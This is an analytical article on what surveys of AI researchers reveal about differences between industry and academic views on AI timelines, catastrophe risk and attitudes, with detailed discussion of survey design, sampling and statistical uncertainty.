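# What surveys of AI researchers show about industry and academic views of AI risk and timelines

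## What the surveys asked, and what would count as a difference between industry and academia

In surveys of AI researchers, people who study or build artificial intelligence forecast its progress and judge its likely effects. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he also asked about the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. By 2022, when they wrote *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues knew of 19 surveys that had asked when machines would match people.

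Some AI researchers hold university posts, others work for companies that build and sell AI, and a fair number do both. Do company researchers expect advanced AI sooner than university researchers do, and do they fear it more or less? There could be reasons for a gap in either direction. Company researchers may see strong systems before outsiders do and conclude that progress is faster than it looks. They also earn their living from the technology, which might lead them to play down its dangers or talk up its power.

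People who discuss "what industry thinks" tend to conflate timelines, risk estimates and attitudes. A timeline is a forecast of when some level of AI will exist, usually the year by which the respondent sees a 50% chance of it. A risk estimate is the probability the respondent gives to an extremely bad outcome then following, such as human extinction. Attitudes include how much the respondent trusts Google or the United Nations with AI, and whether they think safety research deserves more priority.

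A person's answer on one of these need not predict their answers on the others. The surveys below that asked about outcomes told respondents to assume that advanced AI will exist at some point, so someone who expects it in ten years and someone who expects it in three hundred can give the same probability of disaster. People can also support safety research without fearing extinction. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) described such research as work to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which an engineer with no worries about catastrophe could want more of.

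### Three surveys

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee recruited people at three conferences in the summer of 2018 and reported the results in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) and a journal version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020). The two papers by Zhang and colleagues, one on timelines and the other on attitudes, report different parts of a single 2019 questionnaire and draw on the same 524 people.

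| Survey | Fielded | Who was invited | Answers | Workplace recorded? | Catastrophe question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Attendees of conferences on AI theory and on artificial general intelligence; members of the Greek AI association; 100 highly cited AI authors | 170 of 549 | No, only academic discipline | Yes |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | Attendees of two large AI conferences and one on human-level AI | 203 of 406 (164 complete) | Yes, employer and job title, but analysed by role | No |
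| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 524 of 2,652 | Yes, from public web information | Yes |

The 2021 paper reports that the researchers contacted 3,030 people in 2019. Part of the discrepancy is probably due to people recontacted from an earlier survey, whom the 2022 paper counts separately.

### What "high-level machine intelligence" means

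All three surveys asked about AI that can do most human work, usually called "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but their definitions differ enough to matter.

Müller and Bostrom required HLMI to perform at least as well as "a typical human" in "most human professions". They coined the term because phrases like "human-level" provoke resistance and "artificial general intelligence" would have tied the questionnaire to one camp. They later admitted that they perhaps should have explained "most", which could mean most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. "Typical human" is also ambiguous. Read literally, it would require an AI to perform surgery only as well as an ordinary person, though presumably most respondents pictured a typical surgeon.

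Gruetzemacher and colleagues used three thresholds instead of one. They asked when it would be feasible for AI to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. For 90% and 99%, they asked separately about AI systems collectively, which could be many specialised programs, and about a single broadly capable system.

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at machines collectively performing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, each "better than the median human paid to do that task". They took the list of tasks from O*NET, a standard dataset of what current occupations involve, and told respondents to ignore work that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury service. They gave the people they recontacted an older, stricter definition that required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

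Wording of this kind can shift a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a larger 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. The two events look nearly identical, and the researchers could not explain the gap. Comparing university respondents in one survey with company respondents in another would therefore be a mistake unless both groups answered the same question.

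### Two ways of asking for a date

A full forecast is a curve showing the probability that HLMI exists by each future year. Respondents won't fill in a whole curve, so survey designers ask for three points on it, in one of two ways. In the fixed-years framing, respondents give the probability that HLMI will exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they give the number of years until that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

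A consistent forecaster would give the same forecast under either framing. Someone who answers "50%" for 50 years from now should also answer "50 years" when asked about a 50% chance. In practice, respondents give later dates when the years are fixed. In the 2023 survey, the 50% point was 34 years away under fixed years and 17 under fixed probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), on which Zhang and colleagues modelled their questions, found no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate and averaged the two.

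Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities for their HLMI question, as did Gruetzemacher and colleagues for their five scenarios. Their dates would probably be earlier than the combined 2019 figure even if the respondents had held identical views. Framing could also skew comparisons within the 2019 survey, where each person saw only one framing. If a larger share of company researchers than academics happened to get fixed probabilities, company researchers would seem to expect HLMI sooner simply because of how the question was framed.

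### Medians and means

In the 2012–13 answers, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 and the mean was 2081. They differ because the median is the middle answer, while the mean is the average of all the answers, which a few very distant dates can make much later. Nobody could choose a past year, but Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000. If five people answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 1,000 years, the median is 30 and the mean is 220.

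Among 27 of the people whom Zhang and colleagues recontacted, the 2016 answers for a 50% chance had a median of 47 years and a mean of 453. The mean also exceeds the median for probabilities of disaster, because many people answer near zero and a few answer very high. In 2019 the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2% and the mean was 7%. Müller and Bostrom reported the answers to their outcome question only as means, so the 2019 figure comparable to their overall 18% is the 7%. If their 18% is compared with the 2% instead, part of the apparent drop in concern comes from comparing a mean with a median.

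The choice between mean and median matters even more when the two groups differ in size. A single answer of 5,000 years adds about 57 years to the mean of a group of 87 and about 22 years to the mean of a group of 223, but it barely moves the median of either. But the two medians could be identical even if a tenth of one group thought disaster almost certain and nobody in the other group did. A careful comparison includes both the mean and the median, or better still the whole spread of answers.

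The headline dates in the later surveys come from another method. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve whose shape and scale are set by two numbers, to each person's three answers. They took the median of each number across respondents, drew the curve defined by those two medians, and read off the year in which it crosses 50%. A gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. If such doubters were more common in universities than in companies, neither method would show it properly.

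### What a sound comparison needs

Comparing industry with academia requires, at a minimum, a record of where each respondent works. Müller and Bostrom asked for an academic discipline, and the 107 people who chose computer science could include both professors and company engineers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for an employer, but in their published analysis they sorted people into six roles: graduate student, academic, researcher, engineer, executive and founder. A "researcher" could work in a company laboratory or a public institute.

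Many AI researchers have two employers, so anyone comparing industry with academia has to decide how to classify them. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019) describes American computing professors who once spent a day a week consulting and now split their time evenly, or spend four days at a company and one at the university. Such dual affiliations seem to be rare across research disciplines. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an earlier study of authors with several affiliations, which put the share combining a university with a company between under 3% and 4.6%. In the 2019 survey, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues labelled 80% of respondents as working in academia and 35% as working in industry. Because those figures add up to 115%, at least 15% of respondents had both labels, which is at least two in five of those labelled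 as working in industry.

Counting people with two jobs in both groups makes any difference between industry and academia harder to see. If their views are halfway between those of people who work only in companies and those of people who work only in universities, then with the overlap just described, a true gap of ten points between the two single-job groups would show up as about seven. An analyst could instead treat people with two jobs as a separate group, or assign them by where they spend most of their week. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of large technology companies in language-processing research, has an explicit rule that annotators write "DUAL" and list both places. Any of these would do, as long as readers know which one the analyst used.

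A sample's figure differs from the true one by chance, and the standard error measures how large that difference is likely to be. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the sample's figure. For a share p among n people, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). The 2019 timeline data had 223 academic labels and 87 for "industry and other". If about half of each group agreed with some statement, the standard errors would be 3.3 and 5.4 percentage points. Assuming no one is in both groups, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 6.3 points. The confidence interval then extends about 13 points on either side of the observed gap, so an observed gap of five points could mean a true gap of 18 points, or of eight points in the opposite direction. Finding "no significant difference" in a sample of this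 size is therefore weak evidence that the groups agree.

A narrow interval is also easy to misread. Grace and colleagues point out that the interval narrows because more people answered, not because they agree with one another. It accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled. If people who reply differ from those who ignore the invitation, the result is nonresponse bias, which a bigger sample will not correct.

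The sampling frame, the list of people a survey can invite, limits who can represent "industry". Zhang and colleagues warn that by inviting conference authors they may have under-represented company researchers who build products and seldom publish. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the more general concern that selection may favour researchers who are optimistic about what the field can do. In an extreme case of selection, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median near 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment among a self-selected audience at Harvard, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The change in wording and the two years between the surveys explain some of that difference, but probably not most of it.

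Even then, the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to their employers. Region is the clearest example. In the 2016 data of Grace and colleagues, people with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and people with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. If companies drew equally on the two regions, while universities drew a quarter of their staff from Asia and the rest from North America, company researchers would on average expect HLMI in 52 years and university researchers in 63, even though their employers had no effect on their views. This calculation treats the survey figures as simple averages.

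Seniority and field need the same care. A third of the 2019 respondents were doctoral students, most of whom presumably counted as academics. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that forecasts varied with the conference where they had recruited the respondent.

### Choosing an employer and being changed by one

Even if a survey met all of these conditions and found that company researchers were less worried, it would not show that working for a company makes people less worried, because people choose employers partly by what they already believe. Someone who thinks advanced AI is near and will go well has good reason to join a firm that is trying to build it, while someone who thinks the project is reckless has good reason to stay away or leave. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation took up work on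 lethal autonomous weapons. Those are stated intentions about one application, but they suggest how people's beliefs could affect where they work. Companies may also pass over applicants who disapprove of their plans.

A job might bias a person's judgement through money and loyalty, or inform it through daily contact with powerful systems. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research* notes that having a conflict of interest does not imply acting on it. Yue (2023) controlled for each researcher's quality and topic when testing whether corporate involvement changes the impact of research by AI scientists with both academic and industry posts. A similar study of opinions would need to control for what people believed before they took the job.

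That means surveying the same people before and after they move between industry and academia. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they recontacted the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey, but they could match forecasts in both surveys for only 49 people, far too few to learn much from those who had moved in between.

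## Surveys that compared conferences and professional groups

Müller and Bostrom, and later Gruetzemacher and colleagues, compared respondents by the conference they had attended or the list they appeared on. Answers differed between these groups, in one survey by a factor of four. The groups that sound more practical are a poor stand-in for industry, though a reader could easily treat them as one.

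### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The first group, PT-AI, attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in 2011. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, describes the speakers in its summary, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, as a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others such as cognitive scientists. Müller and Bostrom describe the participants as theory-minded and often critical of claims that progress in AI will be easy.

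The artificial general intelligence (AGI) group came from two linked meetings in Oxford in December 2012, one on building AGI and one on its impacts and risks. Müller and Bostrom organised the second and hosted the first. EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. TOP100 consisted of the hundred most cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic and often American.

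| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median year, 50% chance of HLMI | Mean year, 50% chance of HLMI | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 2092 | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 2073 | 24% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 2097 | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 2072 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 2081 | 18% |

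Several people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom invited them once but counted their answers in each of their groups, so the 170 answers came from somewhat fewer than 170 people.

The groups roughly agreed about dates. The median date for HLMI was 2040 among AGI attendees and between 2048 and 2050 in the other three groups, but the TOP100 authors' mean date was a year earlier than the AGI attendees'. The overall median was also 2040. AGI attendees gave 72 of the 170 answers, enough to pull the overall median to their date.

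The groups disagreed much more about what would follow HLMI. The AGI group gave a median probability of 90% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the TOP100 group gave 50%. AGI attendees also put 28% of their probability on an "extremely good" outcome and 24% on an "extremely bad" one, a total of 52%, compared with 28% for the TOP100 group.

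The 18% overall figure for catastrophe therefore depends heavily on who answered. PT-AI and AGI, the two groups that Müller and Bostrom recruited through their own meetings, supplied 115 of the 170 answers. Weighting each group's mean by its number of answers gives, for those two:

(43 × 18 + 72 × 24) / 115 ≈ 22%

and for EETN and TOP100:

(26 × 6 + 29 × 8) / 55 ≈ 7%

The same calculation for all four groups gives 17%, one percentage point below the published figure. Weighting each group by the number of people invited instead of the number who answered gives 12%. The 7% also equals the mean that Zhang and colleagues found among machine learning authors in 2019, so the apparent fall in concern between the two surveys could be due entirely to the choice of respondents.

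The timing of the survey may also have affected the AGI group's answers. The programme, listed in PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*, included Bostrom's keynote "The Superintelligence Control Problem". Müller's editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) records that most attendees of the main meeting also went to the one on impacts and risks. The questionnaire followed about ten days later. The talks may have raised people's estimates, or people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to attend. It is impossible to tell which from a survey taken only after the event.

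### Theoretical and technical, not academic and industrial

Müller and Bostrom call PT-AI and AGI the "theoretical" groups and EETN and TOP100 the "technical" ones. The labels are awkward because Müller and Bostrom also write that the vast majority of AGI participants do technical work. The clearest difference is that the two "theoretical" groups had come to meetings about the foundations or the future of AI, run by people with a known interest in its risks.

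Neither label depends on where a person works. A university professor who builds vision systems is technical, and a company founder with a theory of general intelligence could have been in the AGI group. The PhilEvents listing describes AGI-12 as a gathering of "leading academic and industry researchers". Most of the 38 contributed papers came from universities, but IBM, Fujitsu Laboratories and the small AI company Novamente each had one. So the group most worried about catastrophe included at least some people from companies, though a list of speakers is only weak evidence about the 72 people who answered the survey.

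The technical groups were probably full of academics. The invitation to the TOP100 authors began "Dear Professor". Ranking people by citations over all years favours those with long publishing careers, who tend to have spent them at universities. EETN required members to have published research, so company engineers could qualify, but almost any professor would. The 22% and 7% therefore most likely come from two sets of academics, and shouldn't be read as showing that academics worry and industry doesn't.

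The questionnaire asked respondents for their academic discipline, which 20 people gave as philosophy and 14 as psychology or cognitive science. It also asked them to rate their own expertise from 0 to 9, and the averages were 5.85 on the survey's subject and 6.26 on technical AI work. It did not ask about their employers or anything else about their backgrounds.

Outside the Greek group, each person answered through a unique link, so Müller and Bostrom knew who had replied and could have looked up where they worked. They published the raw answers but named only the people who chose to sign, so an outside analyst could add employers only for those people.

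### The people who did not answer

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would ignore the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longstanding critic of AI who had given a keynote at PT-AI, told them it was biased and "a waste of time". To test whether such people were underrepresented, they chose 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer.

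Three non-respondents answered when Müller and Bostrom followed up. The one from PT-AI gave a later date than that group's median but an earlier one than its mean. The two from TOP100 gave an average of 2025 for a 50% chance of HLMI, 25 years before their group's median. Müller and Bostrom were cautious about such small numbers, but concluded that they had found no support for the worry that respondents' views differed from non-respondents'.

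I'd put it more weakly, since 25 of the 28 still refused, and someone with Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire was presumably among the least likely to agree to answer it.

The check also covered only the dates. Müller and Bostrom left EETN out of it, where nine in ten members had not replied, because they could not tell which ones had.

The 71 TOP100 authors who never replied could have greatly changed the group's average estimate for catastrophe, which was 8% among those who did. The average for all hundred would be about 4% if the nonrespondents would have averaged 2%, and about 13% if they would have averaged 15%.

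Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, objected that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* relied on surveys for its dates. In 2016 he polled elected Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on when superintelligence would arrive. Eighty replied (41%), according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. None expected it within 10 years, while 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never.

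The two polls are mostly compatible, although Etzioni argued that his refuted Bostrom. The TOP100 median for HLMI was 2050, 34 years after Etzioni's poll, and superintelligence would come later still, so a typical TOP100 author would also have chosen "more than 25 years". Stuart Russell did choose it, and then wrote a reply with Allan Dafoe, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The Fellows do look more sceptical in one respect, since a quarter of them said superintelligence would never arrive, whereas only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that HLMI would never reach a 50% chance. Some of that difference arises because superintelligence is a higher bar. Fellows are elected for long and distinguished careers, wherever they spent them, so a list of Fellows has the same defect as the TOP100 as a sample of industry or academia.

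### Gruetzemacher and colleagues' three conferences

In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited participants at two large mainstream conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and at the Human-Level AI Conference (HLAI) in Prague. HLAI was close to a successor of the Oxford meeting that Müller and Bostrom had polled. GoodAI, the company that hosted HLAI, describes it on its *HLAI Conference* page as a merger of three conference series, including the AGI series.

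Across the whole sample, the median forecast was a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years and 99% of them in 50 years. For the 90% level, the median among HLAI attendees was 15 years. The median of a combined sample lies between the medians of its parts, so the median among mainstream attendees must have been at least 25 years, which is at least ten years longer than the HLAI median.

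Attendees at the different conferences made similar forecasts for the following decade and differed only on the more extreme scenarios. Across the whole sample, the median estimates were that AI could already automate 22% of paid tasks and would be able to automate 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

HLAI attendees might also have differed from the others in their jobs or home regions. To separate these influences, the researchers used regression, which estimates how the forecast varies with one characteristic while holding the others fixed. They fitted two equations for each of five scenarios, one for the median forecast and one for its uncertainty. Each equation had ten yes-or-no variables: five for role, three for region, one for having attended HLAI and one for being female. They estimated the equations jointly using a method called seemingly unrelated regressions, which allows for the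 tendency of people who give a late date in one scenario to do so in the others.

There are six roles but only five role variables, so one role must be the baseline, and it appears to be founders. The coefficient for "academic" is then the difference in forecast between an academic and a founder with the same region, conference and gender. A positive coefficient means a later forecast than the baseline. The table gives the coefficients for the median forecast, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none.

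| | 50% of tasks, AI collectively | 90%, collectively | 90%, single system | 99%, collectively | 99%, single system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.70 (0.09) | 0.27 (0.54) | 0.50 (0.19) | 0.13 (0.76) | 0.08 (0.85) |
| Academic | 0.48 (0.25) | 0.02 (0.96) | 0.31 (0.42) | −0.05 (0.90) | −0.09 (0.84) |
| Researcher | 0.73 (0.07) | 0.23 (0.58) | 0.38 (0.30) | −0.09 (0.83) | −0.10 (0.82) |
| Engineer | 0.61 (0.15) | 0.44 (0.33) | 0.52 (0.19) | −0.15 (0.72) | −0.11 (0.81) |
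| Executive | 0.16 (0.73) | 0.52 (0.30) | 0.54 (0.22) | −0.04 (0.94) | 0.23 (0.64) |
| Attended HLAI | −0.38 (0.06) | −0.68 (0.002) | −0.69 (<0.001) | −0.62 (0.002) | −0.77 (<0.001) |

HLAI attendance is associated with earlier forecasts in every column, clearly so in the last four. No role coefficient is significant at the usual 5% level, here or in the equations for uncertainty. Region mattered in some cases, with people in Europe and North America giving earlier dates than people in the baseline region for AI collectively doing 99% of tasks. The sample included only seven women, too few to draw conclusions about gender.

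The researchers then added a variable for 41 people who had answered a test question about the near future with a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, on the theory that such certainty marks a poor forecaster. The HLAI effect remained. Two of the "researcher" coefficients, both for the 50% scenario, now had p-values below the 5% threshold (0.04 and 0.03). But the model has 50 role coefficients, so two or three would be expected to have p-values below 5% by chance even if role made no difference.

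The table cannot rule out that the employer matters. The p-values imply that the academic coefficient in the second column has a standard error of about 0.44, twice that of the HLAI coefficient. The 95% confidence interval for the academic coefficient runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.9. This regression would probably have missed a difference between academics and founders, in either direction, as large as the one between HLAI attendees and everyone else.

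The question is how academics compare with company staff in general, so founders are also the wrong baseline. The closest comparison in the table is between academics and engineers. Subtracting one coefficient from the other puts academics 0.41 earlier for AI collectively doing 90% of tasks, more than half the size of the HLAI effect, and about 0.1 later for 99%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not test these differences, and the published p-values are not enough to test them. The engineer group also leaves out company scientists, who are coded as "researcher". Respondents were asked for their employers, so someone with the original answers could re-sort them into university, company and both.

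The ten variables together explained between 6% and 16% of the variation in median forecasts, so most of the disagreement was among people of the same role, region and conference. The survey had no question about catastrophe, so it provides no data on views of risk.

### What attending a conference can stand in for

The HLAI effect could be an industry effect only if company staff were much more common at one conference than at the others. GoodAI lists Microsoft, DeepMind, Uber AI Labs and Facebook among the organisations represented at HLAI, alongside Cambridge and Harvard. ICML was mixed as well. NAVER LABS Europe's *ICML 2018 a machine learning conference thats reinforcing itself* (2018), a company laboratory's account of the meeting, cites an estimate that about 45% of that year's papers had at least one author with industry involvement.

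Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of HLAI respondents and 45% of the mainstream respondents worked for companies. A difference between the average company and university forecasts would then produce a gap between the conferences only 15% as large. This difference could explain a ten-year gap between the conferences only if company staff expected advanced AI 67 years sooner than academics. A true ten-year difference between the sectors would move the conference averages apart by a year and a half, which a survey of this size could not detect.

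A more likely explanation is what the attendees believed about AGI before they registered. According to Müller's editorial, people in the AGI community believe that existing approaches are in principle sufficient to reach human-level AI in the foreseeable future. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found the same pattern outside surveys, in public predictions made since 2000. The median predicted date for human-level AI was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers.

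AI Impacts offers two explanations for such gaps. People who work directly on AGI may know something that others don't, or the field may attract the people most optimistic about it, who would give early dates even without special knowledge. Both explanations would apply as much to a university laboratory devoted to AGI as to a company.

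## The 2019 survey of machine learning authors, split by workplace

Of the three surveys, only Zhang and colleagues' has published figures for academia and industry side by side. In autumn 2019 they emailed people with papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, as well as respondents to the 2016 survey. The 524 respondents took a median of 17 minutes, and one in ten won a $250 gift card.

Zhang and colleagues took workplaces from public web pages instead of asking respondents, so they could also look up the workplaces of people who had not responded. They did this for a random sample of 446 nonrespondents.

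### Who answered

Company researchers were probably less likely to respond than others, even though the industry share was almost the same among respondents (35%) and sampled non-respondents (36%). Some people had both industry and academic affiliations, so it is better to compare people with an academic post to people without one. Academics made up 80% of respondents but only 68% of the sampled non-respondents, while everyone else made up 20% and 32%. If 524 of 2,652 people answered, as in the 2022 paper, those shares imply that about 22% of academics replied, compared with 13% of everyone else.

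The industry and academia labels add up to 115% for respondents and 104% for non-respondents, so people with both kinds of job were more common among respondents. Without this difference, the industry share would have been lower among respondents than among non-respondents. The "industry" answers therefore come disproportionately from people who also work at a university, who are the company researchers least likely to differ from academics.

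Zhang and colleagues found that academics were still more likely to respond after controlling for region, citations and whether the person was a doctoral student. They saw no "concerning levels of response bias" overall. That seems fair for the survey's headline averages. If academics' timelines were 9% longer than other people's, as estimated from the survey, weighting academics by their true share would move the headline date by less than a year. The finding is less reassuring for a comparison of workplaces, which depends on whether the 13% who replied resemble those who did not.

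The extent of the overlap is unclear. In the questions on the importance of different issues, academics gave 1,610 of the 2,150 ratings (75%) and industry researchers gave 590 (27%), a total of only 102%. Either a good number of people in the attitude data had neither label or few had both. Neither paper explains why this total differs from the 115%.

### Timelines

Across both ways of asking the question, Zhang and colleagues found an overall forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, 41 years after the survey. They then used regression to see which characteristics went with longer or shorter timelines among the 289 people who gave usable forecasts. The outcome was the natural logarithm of the number of years until the date by which each person gave HLMI a 50% chance. Taking the logarithm keeps a few forecasts of several centuries from dominating the result and expresses differences between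 groups as ratios.

The model has one yes-or-no variable for academia. People with both kinds of job presumably count as academics in it, in which case the comparison group is the 66 forecasters with no academic post. Controlling for citations, conference and familiarity with AI safety, the coefficient for academics is 0.087, with a standard error of 0.174. To convert a coefficient on a log scale into a ratio, raise *e* to its power:

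e^0.087 ≈ 1.09

Academics' timelines were thus about 9% longer. The ends of the 95% confidence interval are:

e^(0.087 − 1.96 × 0.174) ≈ 0.78 and e^(0.087 + 1.96 × 0.174) ≈ 1.53

Academics' timelines for HLMI could be anywhere from 22% shorter to 53% longer than those of comparable people outside academia. If the typical person outside academia expected HLMI in 40 years, the best estimate for a comparable academic would be 44 years, with an interval of 31 to 61 years.

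A second model adds gender, career length, region of first degree, the framing of the question and how good or bad the person expected HLMI to be. The academic coefficient rises to 0.176 (standard error 0.177), which means timelines 19% longer for academics, with an interval from 16% shorter to 69% longer. Because this model controls for framing, the result can't be explained by one group having seen one version of the question more often.

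Neither coefficient is close to statistical significance, so the survey found no difference in timelines between academics and others, but it could easily have missed one. The sample had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if academics' timelines were about 63% longer or 39% shorter than other people's. The survey would probably have missed a ten-year gap on a 40-year forecast.

The framing of the question had a clearer effect. Respondents given fixed probabilities predicted much shorter timelines than those given fixed years, with a coefficient of −0.570 (standard error 0.195). This is more than six times the size of the first academic coefficient. The timelines were about 43% shorter, since e^−0.570 is about 0.57. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 57% shorter, but this treats the log coefficient as a percentage.

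Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites these regressions to mention that none of the significant results would survive Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers test many things at once. The framing effect is one of those results, but it is more credible than the correction alone would suggest because the 2016 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues also found it. Nothing else in the 2019 survey gives the academic coefficients similar support. The supplement graphs separate forecast curves for academia and "industry and other", but gives no dates for them.

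How good or bad respondents expected HLMI to be was also unrelated to when they expected it (coefficient −0.028, standard error 0.123). So even if company researchers had expected HLMI sooner, that would have been weak evidence of whether they feared it.

If company researchers know something that outsiders don't, their short-term forecasts should be more accurate. The survey came close to testing this. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2024 AI would learn all Atari games from scratch and beat professional game testers at them. In March 2020, about half a year after most people had answered, DeepMind announced a system that beat the human benchmark. Zhang and colleagues did not split the milestone forecasts by workplace, so the published results don't show whether company researchers had given earlier dates. Only 36 people in the main sample forecast this milestone, of whom perhaps a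 dozen worked in industry.

### The missing breakdown of harm

For the outcome question, 373 people divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". They gave the worst outcome a mean of 7% and a median of 2%. The mean is nearly the same as the 8% from Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 group, but both samples were probably mostly academic, so the similarity is no evidence about industry views.

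Zhang and colleagues did not publish answers to the outcome question by workplace. Their supplement splits the timeline forecasts by nine characteristics, including workplace, but compares the outcome answers only between 2016 and 2019 and between people who saw the older and newer definitions of HLMI. The 2021 paper omits the outcome question. The published results therefore don't show whether company researchers were more or less worried about extinction than academics.

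Outsiders can't calculate the missing figures, because Zhang and colleagues promised respondents privacy and did not release individual answers. They thought people in such a small profession might be identifiable from their details. They could still publish two means and two medians without identifying anyone.

Such a breakdown would be worth having, though it might not settle much. Suppose the answers had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is a guess, and that 80% of the 373 people were academics. The standard error of the difference between academics and everyone else would be:

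15 × √(1/298 + 1/75) ≈ 1.9 points

A difference would then have to be nearly four percentage points to be significant. Means of 6% and 10% would differ significantly, but means of 6% and 8% would not.

### Attitudes

The attitude questions are the only part of the survey with separate averages for academics and industry researchers. Each person rated five issues chosen at random from 13 and five organisations chosen at random from 21. This kept the questionnaire short but left few industry answers per item, sometimes only 19. The last column of the table gives the academic mean minus the industry mean, divided by the standard error of the difference. This calculation assumes that nobody is in both groups, which is roughly right if few people are.

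| Question | Academic mean (standard error; answers) | Industry mean (standard error; answers) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Importance of managing the issue, 0 to 3** | | | |
| Value alignment | 2.36 (0.07; 111) | 2.38 (0.10; 51) | −0.2 |
| Critical system failures | 2.57 (0.05; 135) | 2.53 (0.08; 51) | 0.4 |
| Data privacy | 2.50 (0.06; 125) | 2.71 (0.05; 53) | −2.7 |
| **Trust, 0 to 3** | | | |
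| Scientific associations | 2.17 (0.07; 80) | 1.77 (0.12; 25) | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 0.92 (0.07; 81) | 0.63 (0.09; 27) | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.55 (0.09; 92) | 1.21 (0.18; 19) | 1.7 |
| Google | 1.40 (0.08; 97) | 1.25 (0.13; 37) | 1.0 |
| DeepMind | 1.41 (0.10; 68) | 1.39 (0.16; 30) | 0.1 |
| US military | 0.54 (0.10; 39) | 1.00 (0.19; 19) | −2.1 |
| **Support for work on surveillance tools, −2 to 2** | −0.19 (0.08; 216) | −0.54 (0.14; 77) | 2.2 |
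| **How openly to share trained models, 0 to 5** | 3.54 (0.12; 107) | 3.05 (0.20; 42) | 2.1 |

The two groups differed very little on the two issues closest to catastrophic risk. "Value alignment" meant making sure that AI systems are safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. "Critical system failures" meant events such as a regional power outage lasting several days or a trillion-dollar market crash. Both groups rated both issues between "somewhat important" and "very important". These ratings can't replace the missing figures on harm, because the questions asked what companies and governments should manage carefully over the next ten years. Someone could call alignment very important while giving extinction a probability of 0.1%.

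Respondents rated how far they would trust each organisation to act in the public's best interests if it could strongly shape advanced AI. If anything, industry researchers trusted companies less than academics did. The average score across the ten companies listed was 0.92 from industry researchers and 1.03 from academics, where 1 means "not too much trust". The published figures don't show how people rated their own employers, so industry researchers may have been harsh mainly on their competitors.

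### Testing 21 gaps at once

The largest gap in trust, measured in standard errors, is in trust of non-governmental scientific associations such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The two means differ by 0.40, which is about 2.9 times the standard error of the difference, √(0.07² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.14. Taken alone, that would be strong evidence of a real difference, since chance would produce a gap this large only about four times in a thousand.

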